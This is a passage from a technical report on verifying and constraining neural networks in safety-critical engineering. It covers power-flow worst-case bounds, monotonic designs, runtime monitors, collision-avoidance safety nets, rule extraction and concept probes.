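Other physical laws are algebraic, meaning they involve no rates of change. In an electricity grid, generation must match demand plus losses at every moment. Operators must also keep each generator and line within its limits while minimising cost. They solve this problem, called optimal power flow, repeatedly as demand changes, and a trained network can propose a solution far faster than a conventional solver.

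*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplified DC model, in which the equations are linear. The network takes the demand at each load as input and predicts the output of every generator except one, the slack generator, which supplies the rest. Total power therefore always balances, but a prediction error can push the slack generator past its limit. If demand is 100 MW and the network assigns 30 MW to the other generators, the slack generator must supply 70 MW, even if it can produce only 60 MW.

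Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Mixed-integer programming then found the permitted combination with the largest violation. The grids had 9 to 300 buses, the junctions where lines, loads and generators meet. The table compares the worst violations among 100,000 samples with the proved worst cases, averaged over five trained networks per grid:

| Buses | Maximum total load (MW) | Generator limit, sampled (MW) | Generator limit, proved (MW) | Line limit, sampled (MW) | Line limit, proved (MW) |
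|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

For the 118-bus grid, the average prediction error was only 0.31% of the generators' range, but the worst generator violation was almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The zero for the 57-bus grid is a proof that no permitted demand overloads a line in the DC model. The calculations took an average of about five minutes on a laptop.

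The worst violations occurred at the edges of the permitted range of demand. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed that range by eight percentage points at each end, the worst violations on three of the grids fell by more than 80%. An engineer can therefore train a network on a wider range of demand than it will meet in service. Some of the worst cases may be unrealistic, though, because real loads tend to rise and fall together.

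Adding limit violations to the training penalty also helps. It reduced the worst generator violation by at least 25% in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021).

### The full power-flow equations

The AC model includes voltages and losses, and its equations contain products of unknowns, which make the search much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt that could not find the worst line violation on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

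Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used α,β-CROWN to obtain worst-case bounds for grids of up to 793 buses. They compared two network designs. The first predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow solver, which ensures that power balances. This is 40 to 140 times faster than solving the whole problem conventionally, but the solver's repeated steps are hard for verifiers to analyze, so the team had no worst-case bounds for line flows. The second predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give the power flows. It is at least 6,780 times faster, and the team could verify all the operating limits, but it does not guarantee that power balances.

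The team trained each design with and without a penalty on the worst case. For the voltage network on the 793-bus grid, the penalty cut the proven upper bound on voltage violations from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times. The figure of 53 is physically absurd and reflects a loose bound more than the network's behaviour, since the largest violation in the test data was 0.01 times the normal voltage. The penalty improved what the team could prove, but Giraud and colleagues accept that 0.35 may still be too large for widespread use. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that no line exceeds its limit.

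The same training made the power balance worse. On the 793-bus grid, the average mismatch at an individual load rose from 10.5% to 15.1% of its active power, the part that does useful work. Over the whole grid the mismatch was only about 1%, because surpluses in some places cancelled shortages in others, so an assessor should ask for the balance at each bus as well as the total. These figures are test averages, and the paper gives no worst-case limit for the mismatch at individual loads.

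Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, use a network trained on the intact grid to estimate what happens when a line fails. They feed its answer back in, with corrected power values at the two ends of the failed line, until the answer stops changing. They prove conditions under which this process converges, and certify that these conditions hold for every line failure they tested on a 118-bus grid. The process can still converge to a wrong answer if the network is inaccurate, so the certificate does not limit how far the answer can violate the power balance.

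### When the law is not enough

The law itself may be an approximation. The DC model assumes constant voltage levels and ignores losses, so the proof for the 57-bus grid does not rule out an overloaded line in the real grid. Similarly, if a groundwater equation has the wrong value for how strongly the soil absorbs the pollutant, a network could satisfy it perfectly and still predict clean water at a contaminated well. Engineers have to validate the equation against measurements, as they would for a conventional solver.

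A network can also satisfy a correct law and still predict wrongly, because most laws have many solutions. The function û(t) = 0 satisfies u′ = −u exactly, but it is wrong for a quantity that starts at 1, so certificates for physics-informed networks must also limit the starting and boundary errors. Balance laws rule out even fewer wrong predictions. If a separator splits 100 kilograms of liquid an hour into flows of 80 and 20, a network that predicts 50 and 50 still satisfies the mass balance.

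As with exhaustive testing, the computation required rises steeply with the number of dimensions. For this reason, Hsiang and colleagues could not use their tighter method on two-dimensional problems, although a modified version of interval arithmetic worked well on them. Long predictions of chaotic systems are also difficult, because the factor that converts residual to error grows exponentially with time. The residual can still show where a prediction stops satisfying the equation. In a 25-step prediction of one chaotic system, the certified residual stayed below 10 for eight steps and then jumped to about 100,000.

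Some tasks have no known closed-form equation that governs everything the network predicts, so a residual cannot be calculated. Hsiang and colleagues also examined a network of this kind, a global weather network with 572.5 million parameters. They proved instead that its forecast for one July afternoon did not exceed 47.24 °C anywhere in California, including between the grid points. This limit applies only to the forecast, so the actual temperature could still have been higher.

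## Enforcing a rule by design or at run time

All the checks described so far take place after training, and many end with a counterexample. An engineer can instead build the network so that it cannot break the rule, or add conventional software that checks each output in service and replaces it when necessary.

### Monotonicity from the signs of the weights

Monotonicity is one of the easiest rules to build in. Suppose that no weight in a network is negative, and that the activation function φ in each layer (ReLU, for example) never falls as its input rises. Take two inputs x and x′, where every entry of x′ is at least as large as the same entry of x. In the first layer,

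W(x′ − x) ≥ 0, so Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b, and therefore φ(Wx + b) ≤ φ(Wx′ + b)

The same step works for every later layer, so f(x) ≤ f(x′). The toy runway network does not meet the condition because two of its weights are −100.

Many rules concern only some inputs. For example, a braking estimate should never fall as the water gets deeper, but there may be no such rule for air temperature. The engineer then constrains the first-layer weights for water depth and all weights in later layers, and leaves the first-layer weights for temperature free. If the output must never rise with an input, that input's first-layer weights have to be zero or negative.

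Under this constraint, the output of a network that uses only ReLU can only get steeper as an input rises, so the network could not fit a distance that levels off in deep water. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (Alif and Afrin, 2026) uses an earlier design that avoids this. In each hidden layer, a third of the units use ReLU, another third use −ReLU(−z), which gets flatter as z rises, and the rest use a function that is flat at both ends.

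This guarantee also holds under rounding, which can break a property proved in exact arithmetic. If one number is at least as large as another, it remains so after the computer rounds both. Every multiplication by a non-negative weight, every addition and every ReLU therefore preserves this order, provided the computer performs the operations in the same sequence for both inputs. An assessor can check the condition on the weights by reading their signs in the deployed file.

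### Networks that rise and fall

Some quantities rise with an input over one range and fall over another. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, represent them as the difference between two monotone networks:

f(x) = p(x) − q(x)

Neither p nor q ever falls as an input rises. If every input lies between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, then

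p(a) − q(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ p(b) − q(a)

The engineer can therefore prove output limits by running the network at two points, without a verifier. The design alone does not impose a trend, since f can rise or fall. To make f monotone in one input, the engineer can leave that input out of q.

The limits are tighter or looser depending on how training divides the function between p and q. For example, 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. Writing it as x − 2·ReLU(x − 1) gives limits of −2 and 2, while min(x, 1) − ReLU(x − 1) gives −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the distance between a function's limits is at least the size of its rises and falls added together, which is 2 here.

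They also train the network to keep this distance small. On a model of connected water tanks, the limits were originally 1.88 times as far apart as the outputs found by sampling. A light penalty on the distance removed almost all of the excess, and the network still accounted for 99.98% of the variation in the data. The heaviest penalty reduced that figure to 86%.

On a one-input test problem with eight layers, the limits were about 5% wider than those of the linear-relaxation method α-CROWN and took about 1/20,000 of the time to compute. With only two layers they were almost six times too wide. These are small regression problems, so the results are weak evidence about perception networks.

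### Correcting the output

For limits on the output, the engineer can add a final step that moves any forbidden output to the nearest allowed one. With a single output this means clipping it to the range. With several, the final step is a projection:

y* = the point closest to y that satisfies Cy ≤ d

Suppose 100 kilograms of liquid an hour enter the separator, and the network predicts outlet flows of 83 and 21, which add up to 104. The projection changes these to the nearest pair that balances, 81 and 19. If the true flows are 80 and 20, this reduces the error. The projection never moves an output further from the true answer if the true answer satisfies the rule and the allowed region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the rule is wrong, the projection can make a correct output wrong.

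A cap also doesn't show that the network is accurate. As Adelard observes, a random number generator could stay within a safe range too. The developers need separate evidence of accuracy, and they have to show that every combination of values the cap allows is safe.

Projection cannot enforce monotonicity, because the final step sees only one input at a time and the rule compares two.

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly hoped for networks in which each parameter has a meaning. Their design, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), represents knowledge as fuzzy rules. For example, a rule might set the fuel flow to about 0.4 if the engine is hot and its speed is rising. "Hot" is a matter of degree, so several rules can apply at once, and networks of this type typically return a weighted average of the rules' outputs. Such an average always lies between the smallest and largest outputs, so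 if every rule's output must stay between 0.2 and 0.6, the network's output will too.

*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applies the design to aircraft engine control. The network can adapt as the engine wears, while safety constraints limit the failures Kurd and Kelly identified. The paper is a serious attempt to give a network more than an advisory role, but its results come from a simulated engine.

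### Penalties during training

A penalty leaves the network's design alone and makes violations costly during training. To discourage f from falling as input xᵢ rises, the training program minimises

prediction error + λ · average of ReLU(−∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The term ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to that input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Only negative slopes add to the penalty. However, the program calculates slopes at a limited number of points and may allow a few small violations to get a better fit.

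Alif and Afrin measured how well this works in federated learning, where several organisations train one network without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records, and a server averages the weights. The study covered 1,320 training runs on six tasks, none of which involved industrial equipment. The tasks included credit rating, heart disease and reoffending.

Without a penalty, the networks broke at least one monotonicity rule on 7% to 87% of the input domain, depending on the task. Penalising violations at recorded cases cut this to 5% or less. Adding random points from the whole domain cut it to 0.6% or less, and adding counterexamples found by a search cut it to about 0.1% at most. Neither these penalties nor the sign-constrained design changed accuracy much. On every task, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one stayed within half a percentage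 point of the unconstrained network's.

The penalty has to match the rule, though. Alif and Afrin also tried penalising random pairs of records in which the record with the higher input had the lower prediction. Such records differ in every input, so this can penalise even a perfectly monotone network. At its strongest setting, this penalty reduced accuracy on every task, and the share of the heart-disease domain with violations rose from 50% to 87%.

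They then tried to certify a sample of the networks, with 51 rule checks for each training method. In each check, a program searched for counterexamples and, if it found none, used branch and bound with interval bounds for 30 seconds. The sign-constrained networks passed all 51 checks by construction, while the penalised networks passed none. Even with the most effective penalty, the search found genuine counterexamples in 63% of the checks, so no verifier could have certified more than the remaining 37%. A tool with tighter bounds and more time might have certified some of the remaining cases.

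Averaging networks can also break a rule that each of them obeys. The functions ReLU(2x) and −3·ReLU(2 − x) never fall as x rises, but averaging their weights and biases gives −ReLU(0.5x + 1), which does fall. An average of non-negative weights is still non-negative, so averaging on the server cannot break a sign constraint.

### Constraints and verification in a ground-failure study

During an earthquake, wet ground can lose its strength and slide sideways towards a riverbank or another open edge. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) checked models that predict where this lateral spreading will happen. The data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and the ground had spread at 42% of them. Each model has four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, ground slope and peak acceleration,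 which measures the strength of the shaking in units of gravity (g).

The models are built from decision trees and are not neural networks. A tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the peak acceleration is below 0.42 g, and ends at a number. The main model adds the numbers from 100 trees and predicts spreading if the total is positive. Because the total is constant within each of a finite number of boxes, the solver Z3 can check a rule exactly. Kumar wrote four:

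- A: the model never predicts spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep.
- B: stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- C: the model never predicts spreading more than 2.5 km from an open edge if the peak acceleration is below 0.35 g.
- D: rule C holds where the ground is almost flat. A model that satisfies C therefore satisfies D as well.

Kumar also tested explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input and a table for each pair of inputs. Monotone constraints forced some inputs to have the expected trend:

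| Model | Constrained inputs | Test accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trees | None | 82.5% | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| 100 trees | Groundwater, distance, shaking | 69.3% | Violated | Proved | Violated | Violated |
| Boosting machine | None | 80.1% | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Boosting machine | Shaking | 70.5% | Violated | Proved | Violated | Violated |
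| Boosting machine | All four | 67.2% | Violated | Proved | Proved | Proved |

In two of the three constrained models, the constraints repaired rule B and left the other three violated. An engineer who added the constraints without checking the model again would have missed those violations. Kumar recommends a verify-fix-verify loop, in which the engineer checks the model, uses the counterexamples to choose a correction, and checks it again. Constraining all four inputs left only rule A violated, and the solver's counterexample was marginal, with a 50.3% chance of spreading at a groundwater depth of 5.003 m. The constraint makes the risk fall as the groundwater gets deeper, but doesn't determine how low the risk must be at 5 m.

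Ordinary testing would probably have missed some of these faults. For the unconstrained trees, a grid of 1.6 billion test points contained no violation of rule C, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violation occupies a strip only 5 m wide, on very flat ground, and the predicted chance of spreading at the counterexample is 54%, so it demonstrates the method well but is a fairly mild fault. The violations of rule A are more serious. At one point with groundwater at 5.65 m, the same model predicted spreading with 91% confidence.

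Kumar proved rule B for the constrained trees in two ways. Comparing two copies of the whole model took 480 seconds. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total, and this is enough because if no tree's output ever decreases, their sum cannot decrease either.

Accuracy fell by about 10 to 13 percentage points, and a model that always predicted "no spreading" would be right at 58% of the sites. Alif and Afrin found almost no loss, so the size of the loss evidently depends on the data. The inputs here leave out soil type. If the strongest shaking happened to occur on firm ground, an unconstrained model would score better by breaking rule B. Some of the lost accuracy might therefore have been of little use in another earthquake.

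Rules A, C and D each concern a single prediction, so an engineer could also enforce them by having the software return "no spreading" whenever a site meets the conditions of one of these rules. With the constrained trees, this correction would satisfy all four rules, because it never makes the predicted risk fall as the shaking gets stronger. Kumar suggests such a step for future work. However, it would leave the underlying fault in place, because a model that is wrong with groundwater at 5.1 m is probably also wrong at 4.9 m, where the correction does not apply.

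### How a monitor works

A monitor leaves the network as it is and checks each output in service. Suppose the aircraft stores the validated braking distances for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 mm of water, and the sensor reads 7 mm:

1. Input check: the monitor confirms that 7 mm lies within the operating domain.
2. Independent calculation: it looks up the distances for 6 and 8 mm, which are 1,240 m and 1,320 m. More water never shortens the distance, so the true value lies in this envelope.
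3. Comparison: the toy network returns 1,180 m, which is outside the envelope, so the monitor blocks it.
4. Fallback: the system displays 1,320 m instead. This is 40 m too long, but it errs on the safe side.
5. Recovery: the monitor lets the network's estimates through again once they have stayed within the envelope for, say, ten seconds. Otherwise the display might keep switching between the two sources.

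The monitor limits the error but does not remove it. At 7.5 mm the network returns 1,250 m, which lies within the envelope although the true distance is 1,300 m.

Adelard distinguishes monitors by whether they watch a component's inputs, internal state or outputs. Its monitor architecture has a safe region, where the system creates no hazard, and an effective region, where the supplier's specifications and tests indicate that the component works. The operational envelope, the conditions in which the component should normally run, lies inside both. If conditions drift outside the envelope but remain in both regions, the system may recover without help. The monitor must act when either safety or effectiveness is at risk.

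These boundaries are hard to draw for a real network, because tests cannot guarantee good performance throughout the effective region. A program can easily check a water depth, but checking whether a photograph was taken in suitable light is much harder. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs usually depends on the training data, so Adelard advises against relying heavily on it. The network's confidence score is no substitute, because it comes from the network being checked and is not a reliable probability.

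The fallback is often the weak point. Adelard expects that a person will usually have to take over, because a conventional program can rarely do the same job. The braking example avoids this difficulty because a coarse table is safe, though wasteful. A robot's system might simulate a planned sequence of movements before carrying it out, since recognising a bad plan can be easier than finding a good one.

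### Safety nets for networks that replace tables

When the network replaces a finite table, engineers can find all its errors at the table's grid points in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for the two open collision-avoidance systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had built. They trained networks on every table entry, tested them on the same entries, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In service, the software rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network.

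The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point because it corrects the network wherever the network is wrong, so a worse network only needs more corrections. The horizontal networks were right at 99.65% of the points, and the whole system occupied 4.76 MiB. The vertical networks were right at 97.77%, but their system took 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the corrections. Both systems fit on current avionics hardware and respond in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

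Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with a table of at least 4 GiB for the operational system, which covers far more situations than the open systems. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each point of the two grids, which have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million points. At one byte per entry, such lists would give exactly the same answers in about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that compact storage could shrink the vertical system to 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink its list to about 17 MiB. The study therefore demonstrates the guarantee but not a saving in memory. The networks might still save memory on the much larger grids of the operational systems, which the study did not test.

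The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net for part of ACAS Xu that covered the space between grid points at fixed aircraft speeds. Its developers divided that space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They stored the table's advice for every box where they could not prove agreement.

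### False alarms, blind spots and shared faults

A monitor can cause problems by blocking good outputs. If it checks once a second and wrongly intervenes once in 10,000 checks, it will raise a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload. People may also learn to ignore a monitor that raises frequent alarms.

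A wider envelope reduces false alarms but lets larger errors through. Waiting for three violations in a row also reduces false alarms, and works well against brief sensor noise. With one check a second, though, this adds a two-second delay, in which an aircraft rolling at 70 metres a second covers 140 metres. The monitor still has to act early enough for the fallback to work.

An output monitor cannot catch every hazard. If a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no bounding box for the monitor to check, so the system needs another source of information, such as radar. A series of actions can also be dangerous even when each one is acceptable. Adelard points out that with a fully autonomous system, a monitor may be able to react only after the system has entered an unsafe state.

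Shared faults can remove much of the benefit of a monitor. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous estimate gets through once in 100,000 landings. But if both use the same water sensor, and it reads dangerously low once in 10,000 landings, the system fails at least that often. The monitor and the network can also share a mistaken physical model, a processor or a gap in the training data. A safety net likewise reproduces any mistake in the table.

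### What remains to be verified

The methods leave different work for an assessor:

| Method | What it guarantees | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-constrained weights | The trend, for every input | The rule, the deployed weights and the accuracy |
| Projection | The stated limits on every output | The limits, the accuracy and whether the calculation always finishes in time |
| Training penalty | Nothing | The whole rule, with a verifier |
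| Safety net | Agreement with the table at every grid point | The table and the behaviour between grid points |
| Monitor | Outputs within the envelope, if the monitor and its sensors work | The envelope, the shared faults, the fallback and its timing |

For the runway estimate, the monitor gives the same 80 m error limit as a sign constraint combined with the six tests. The sign constraint raises no false alarms and needs no fallback, but a memory fault that turns a positive weight negative could break its guarantee. The monitor would still catch the resulting error if the estimate fell outside the envelope, so an engineer has good reason to use both.

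## Reading rules and concepts out of a trained network

Every check described so far starts with a rule that someone has written down. In rule extraction, a program instead produces if–then rules that imitate a trained network, and an engineer reads them to see whether they make sense. The aim is to give a network something like the readable rules of an expert system.

### Two ways to extract rules

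Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, reviewed more than twenty methods in a thesis that Rolls-Royce helped to fund. Decompositional methods read the weights and turn each unit into a rule. Suppose a network warns pilots about difficult landings, and one of its units has three yes-or-no inputs: a wet runway (w), worn brakes (b) and a tailwind (t). Its output, with invented weights, is

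h = σ(3w + 2b + 2t − 4)

The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. The extraction program treats the unit as on whenever the sum in brackets is above zero. That happens when a wet runway is combined with worn brakes or a tailwind, so that becomes the unit's rule. The program repeats this step for the later layers and substitutes each layer's rules into the next until the rules give the network's output in terms of its inputs.

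Pedagogical methods run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and fit rules or a decision tree to the resulting pairs, without using the weights. The fitted model is called a surrogate, as is the network that Airbus wants to use in place of its braking model, but here the surrogate has to be readable.

### What 99% fidelity can hide

The usual measure of an extracted rule set or surrogate g is its fidelity to the network f:

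fidelity = share of inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)

Suppose the surrogate agrees with the network on 9,900 of 10,000 landings, a fidelity of 99%. If only 50 landings were on runways with deep water, the 100 disagreements could include all 50. The network might then give no warning for any of them, while the engineer reads a sensible rule from the surrogate that always warns about deep water.

More generally, if the dangerous cases make up a share p of the inputs and the fidelity is F, the surrogate can disagree with the network on a share of the dangerous cases as high as

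(1 − F)/p, or all of them if this exceeds 1

Extracted rules with 99% fidelity agree with the network on 99% of inputs, but they could still disagree with it on a fifth of the dangerous cases if those make up 5% of the inputs, and on all of them if they make up 0.5%. To guarantee agreement on 90% of the dangerous cases when they make up 0.5% of the inputs, the overall fidelity would have to be 99.95%.

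The engineer can reduce this problem by measuring fidelity separately for the dangerous cases. This is easier than measuring accuracy in those cases, because fidelity only requires comparing the surrogate's outputs with the network's, and the engineer can compute both without, for example, landing an aircraft in deep water.

### Rules that are not equivalent to the network

Corbett-Clark's main criticism is that most extraction methods do not guarantee a fixed relationship between the extracted rules and the network. They are new learning methods that start from a network, so their rules cannot be said to explain it.

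In the landing example, the extracted rules can give a different answer from the network. With a wet runway and worn brakes, the sum is 1 and the unit's output is 0.73, which the extraction program rounds up to 1. Suppose the network warns the pilot when two such units add up to more than 1.5. If both are at 0.73, their total is 1.46 and the network gives no warning. In the extracted rules, both outputs are rounded up to 1, so the total is 2 and the pilot gets a warning. Corbett-Clark also cites a proof that networks of sigmoid units can compute some yes-or-no functions that no network of on-off units with the same layout can.

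The difference matters most when someone verifies the rules in place of the network. Beyene and Sahu (2022), in *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, did this for a simulated car whose network steers from a camera image. They extracted 1,382 to 12,414 rules for each of four driving scenarios, then used a solver to check the rules against a collision-avoidance requirement, which took 2 to 43 minutes per scenario. They propose using such rules as evidence for certification.

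The solver's result applies only to the rules, and Beyene and Sahu give no figure for how closely the rules match the network. The rules also take the vehicles' positions, speeds and directions as input instead of the camera image. If glare causes the network to make an error about the road, the rules cannot reproduce it because they have no input for glare.

Some methods guarantee that the extracted rules agree with the network. Thrun's method, from the mid-1990s, proposes a rule and uses linear programming to check that the network gives the same answer everywhere the rule applies. The check is sound but incomplete, meaning that it accepts only correct rules but may reject some correct ones. Thrun tried it on a network with five inputs that determines whether the tip of a robot arm is above a table. Ten rules covered 30.2% of the space within the arm's reach, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%.

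Corbett-Clark puts the largest acceptable rule set at about a dozen rules, and argues that guaranteed agreement inherently trades off against the share of cases the rules cover. The thesis's method accepts partial coverage. It approximates the boundary between two classes with flat pieces, then describes the regions on either side by their closeness to a typical case. The final explanation of a network that diagnoses heart disease has two rules.

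A few guaranteed rules with a stated gap in coverage are better evidence for an assessor than a complete set with unknown errors, because the engineer can investigate the gap by other means but doesn't know where in the complete set to look for errors.

### Asthma and the risk of death from pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. It tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case.

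Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. On another set, their advantage over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

The project also trained a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population.

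A model that used this pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed might have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had kept them alive. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the danger. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so predicting a low risk for them would have counted as accurate.

Caruana and colleagues did not deploy the network. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

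This case supports a narrower conclusion than the one it is often cited for, that opaque models are dangerous. The rule program was trained on the patient records, not on the network's outputs, so it was not a surrogate and had no fidelity to measure. Its rule exposed a problem with using these records for this decision. The team then reasonably inferred that the network had learned the same pattern, since it had learned from the same kind of data. A simple monotonicity test could have checked this directly by switching the asthma input from "no" to "yes" in each record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. Nobody had a reason to run that test until the readable rule appeared.

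The old rule program also missed some patterns. Two decades later the researchers trained a readable model much like the boosting machines that Kumar used for ground failure. It had 56 curves and tables and scored 0.857 on 4,352 test patients, about as well as the networks had. Its curves showed the asthma pattern, and also a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to these conditions and notes that the rule program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. An assessor who had read the program's rules, corrected the one about asthma and approved the network would have overlooked these patterns.

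So a readable model trained on the same data can reveal a misleading pattern that the network has probably also learned. If the readable model shows nothing suspicious, that is only weak evidence that the network is sound. Judging whether such a pattern is a problem takes someone who knows both the subject and what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want the asthma pattern left in, because asthmatic patients do die less often under current treatment.

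### Finding a leg inside an image network

Rules about patients or runways use inputs that people already understand. An image network receives only pixels, so rules about heads and legs could not be applied to the pedestrian detector discussed earlier. Concept analysis tries to locate concepts like these in the network's intermediate layers.

At each position p in an image, a layer produces a list of numbers a(p). The engineer takes photographs in which people have marked the legs, for example, and trains a small additional model, often called a probe, on those numbers:

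c(p) = σ(v·a(p) + k)

The weights v define a direction in the layer's output space. The further a(p) lies in that direction, the closer c(p) is to 1, which means "leg here". The detector itself does not change.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used such probes to test the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If the probes find a leg where the detector reports nobody, it may have missed a pedestrian. The outputs are degrees of confidence, so the rule needs a form of logic that works with numbers between 0 and 1. In one of the versions they tried, the alarm value is

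M = s(1 − q)

where s is the confidence that a body part is present and q is the confidence that the same pixel belongs to a person. A leg at 0.9 and a person at 0.1 give an alarm value of 0.81. If the person is also at 0.9, the value drops to 0.09.

They tested two published detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, on ordinary photographs, using probes to locate eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. The probes were fairly inaccurate. The area they marked and the correct area overlapped by at most 44% of their combined area for eyes in Mask R-CNN, and by only 14% for ankles in EfficientDet.

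Both detectors scored almost perfectly on the rule, averaging between 0.975 and 0.994. These averages cover all pixels, including those with no body part, where the rule holds automatically. The high scores therefore come largely from sky, road and walls, and have the same weakness as 99% fidelity.

A better test is whether the alarm picks out the images in which the detector missed a large part of a person. The chance that it ranked a faulty image above a sound one was about 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Schwalbe and colleagues stress that for EfficientDet the alarm could catch at least 98% of the faulty images while being right at least 60% of the time. But the reported scores suggest that well over half of that detector's images counted as faulty, so an alarm that went off for every image would have done almost as well.

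At a stricter setting, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the alarm caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. That is far too few for a safety monitor, though the alarm could help developers choose images to examine. In the images with the worst scores, the researchers found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse the features of people with those of animals and puppets. Developers can address these specific faults with new training images.

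The paper calls this verification, but in this report's terms it is testing, because it covers only the images tried. The rule also depends on assumptions about anatomy. The paper's second rule, that every person should have a visible body part, could count against a correctly detected pedestrian in a long coat. The probes rely on the detector's own layers, so if those layers do not respond to a pedestrian at all, there will be neither a detection nor an alarm.

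### Concept analysis in a safety argument

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis on image networks for cars, sets out a template for the part of a safety argument that concerns the network. It divides the argument according to three types of error:

- The network fails to generalise from its training data, for example because it has overfitted.
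- Its output is not robust.
- Its internal logic is wrong.

Evidence for the argument comes from a catalogue of methods, sorted by the stage of development at which they apply and by whether they improve the network, prove something about it or reduce the remaining risk. The local stability proofs described earlier would support the claim about robustness. Concept analysis is meant to support the claim about internal logic. An engineer could use it to check that a pedestrian detector represents eyes and legs, or that its representation of a leg does not depend on the person's height. The thesis also uses concepts as the terms in readable surrogates.

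The template is useful because it makes gaps visible, and Schwalbe acknowledges that gaps remain. Its third claim is the hardest to support, because a probe can find a concept that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has two units with activations a₁ and a₂, and the network's output is 5a₁. If a₂ is high exactly when an eye is visible, a probe can detect eyes perfectly from a₂. But the output does not depend on a₂, so the network does not use the information the probe found.

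Experiments support the objection. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to reports that probes and several other methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

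One such test for a concept probe is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If it works nearly as well there, the probe's success on the trained network is weak evidence of what training produced. The engineer should also change the layer's outputs along the direction v and see whether the detections change, which they would not in the two-unit example.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. An alarm for missed pedestrians only needs to find legs reliably, whether or not the detector uses them, but a claim that the detector's internal logic is right requires evidence that the detector does use them.

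### Proofs built from an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability goes further than probing by trying to identify the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. This often involves tracing circuits, which are groups of connected units that do one part of the task. Again, the explanation has to be checked. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this by using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

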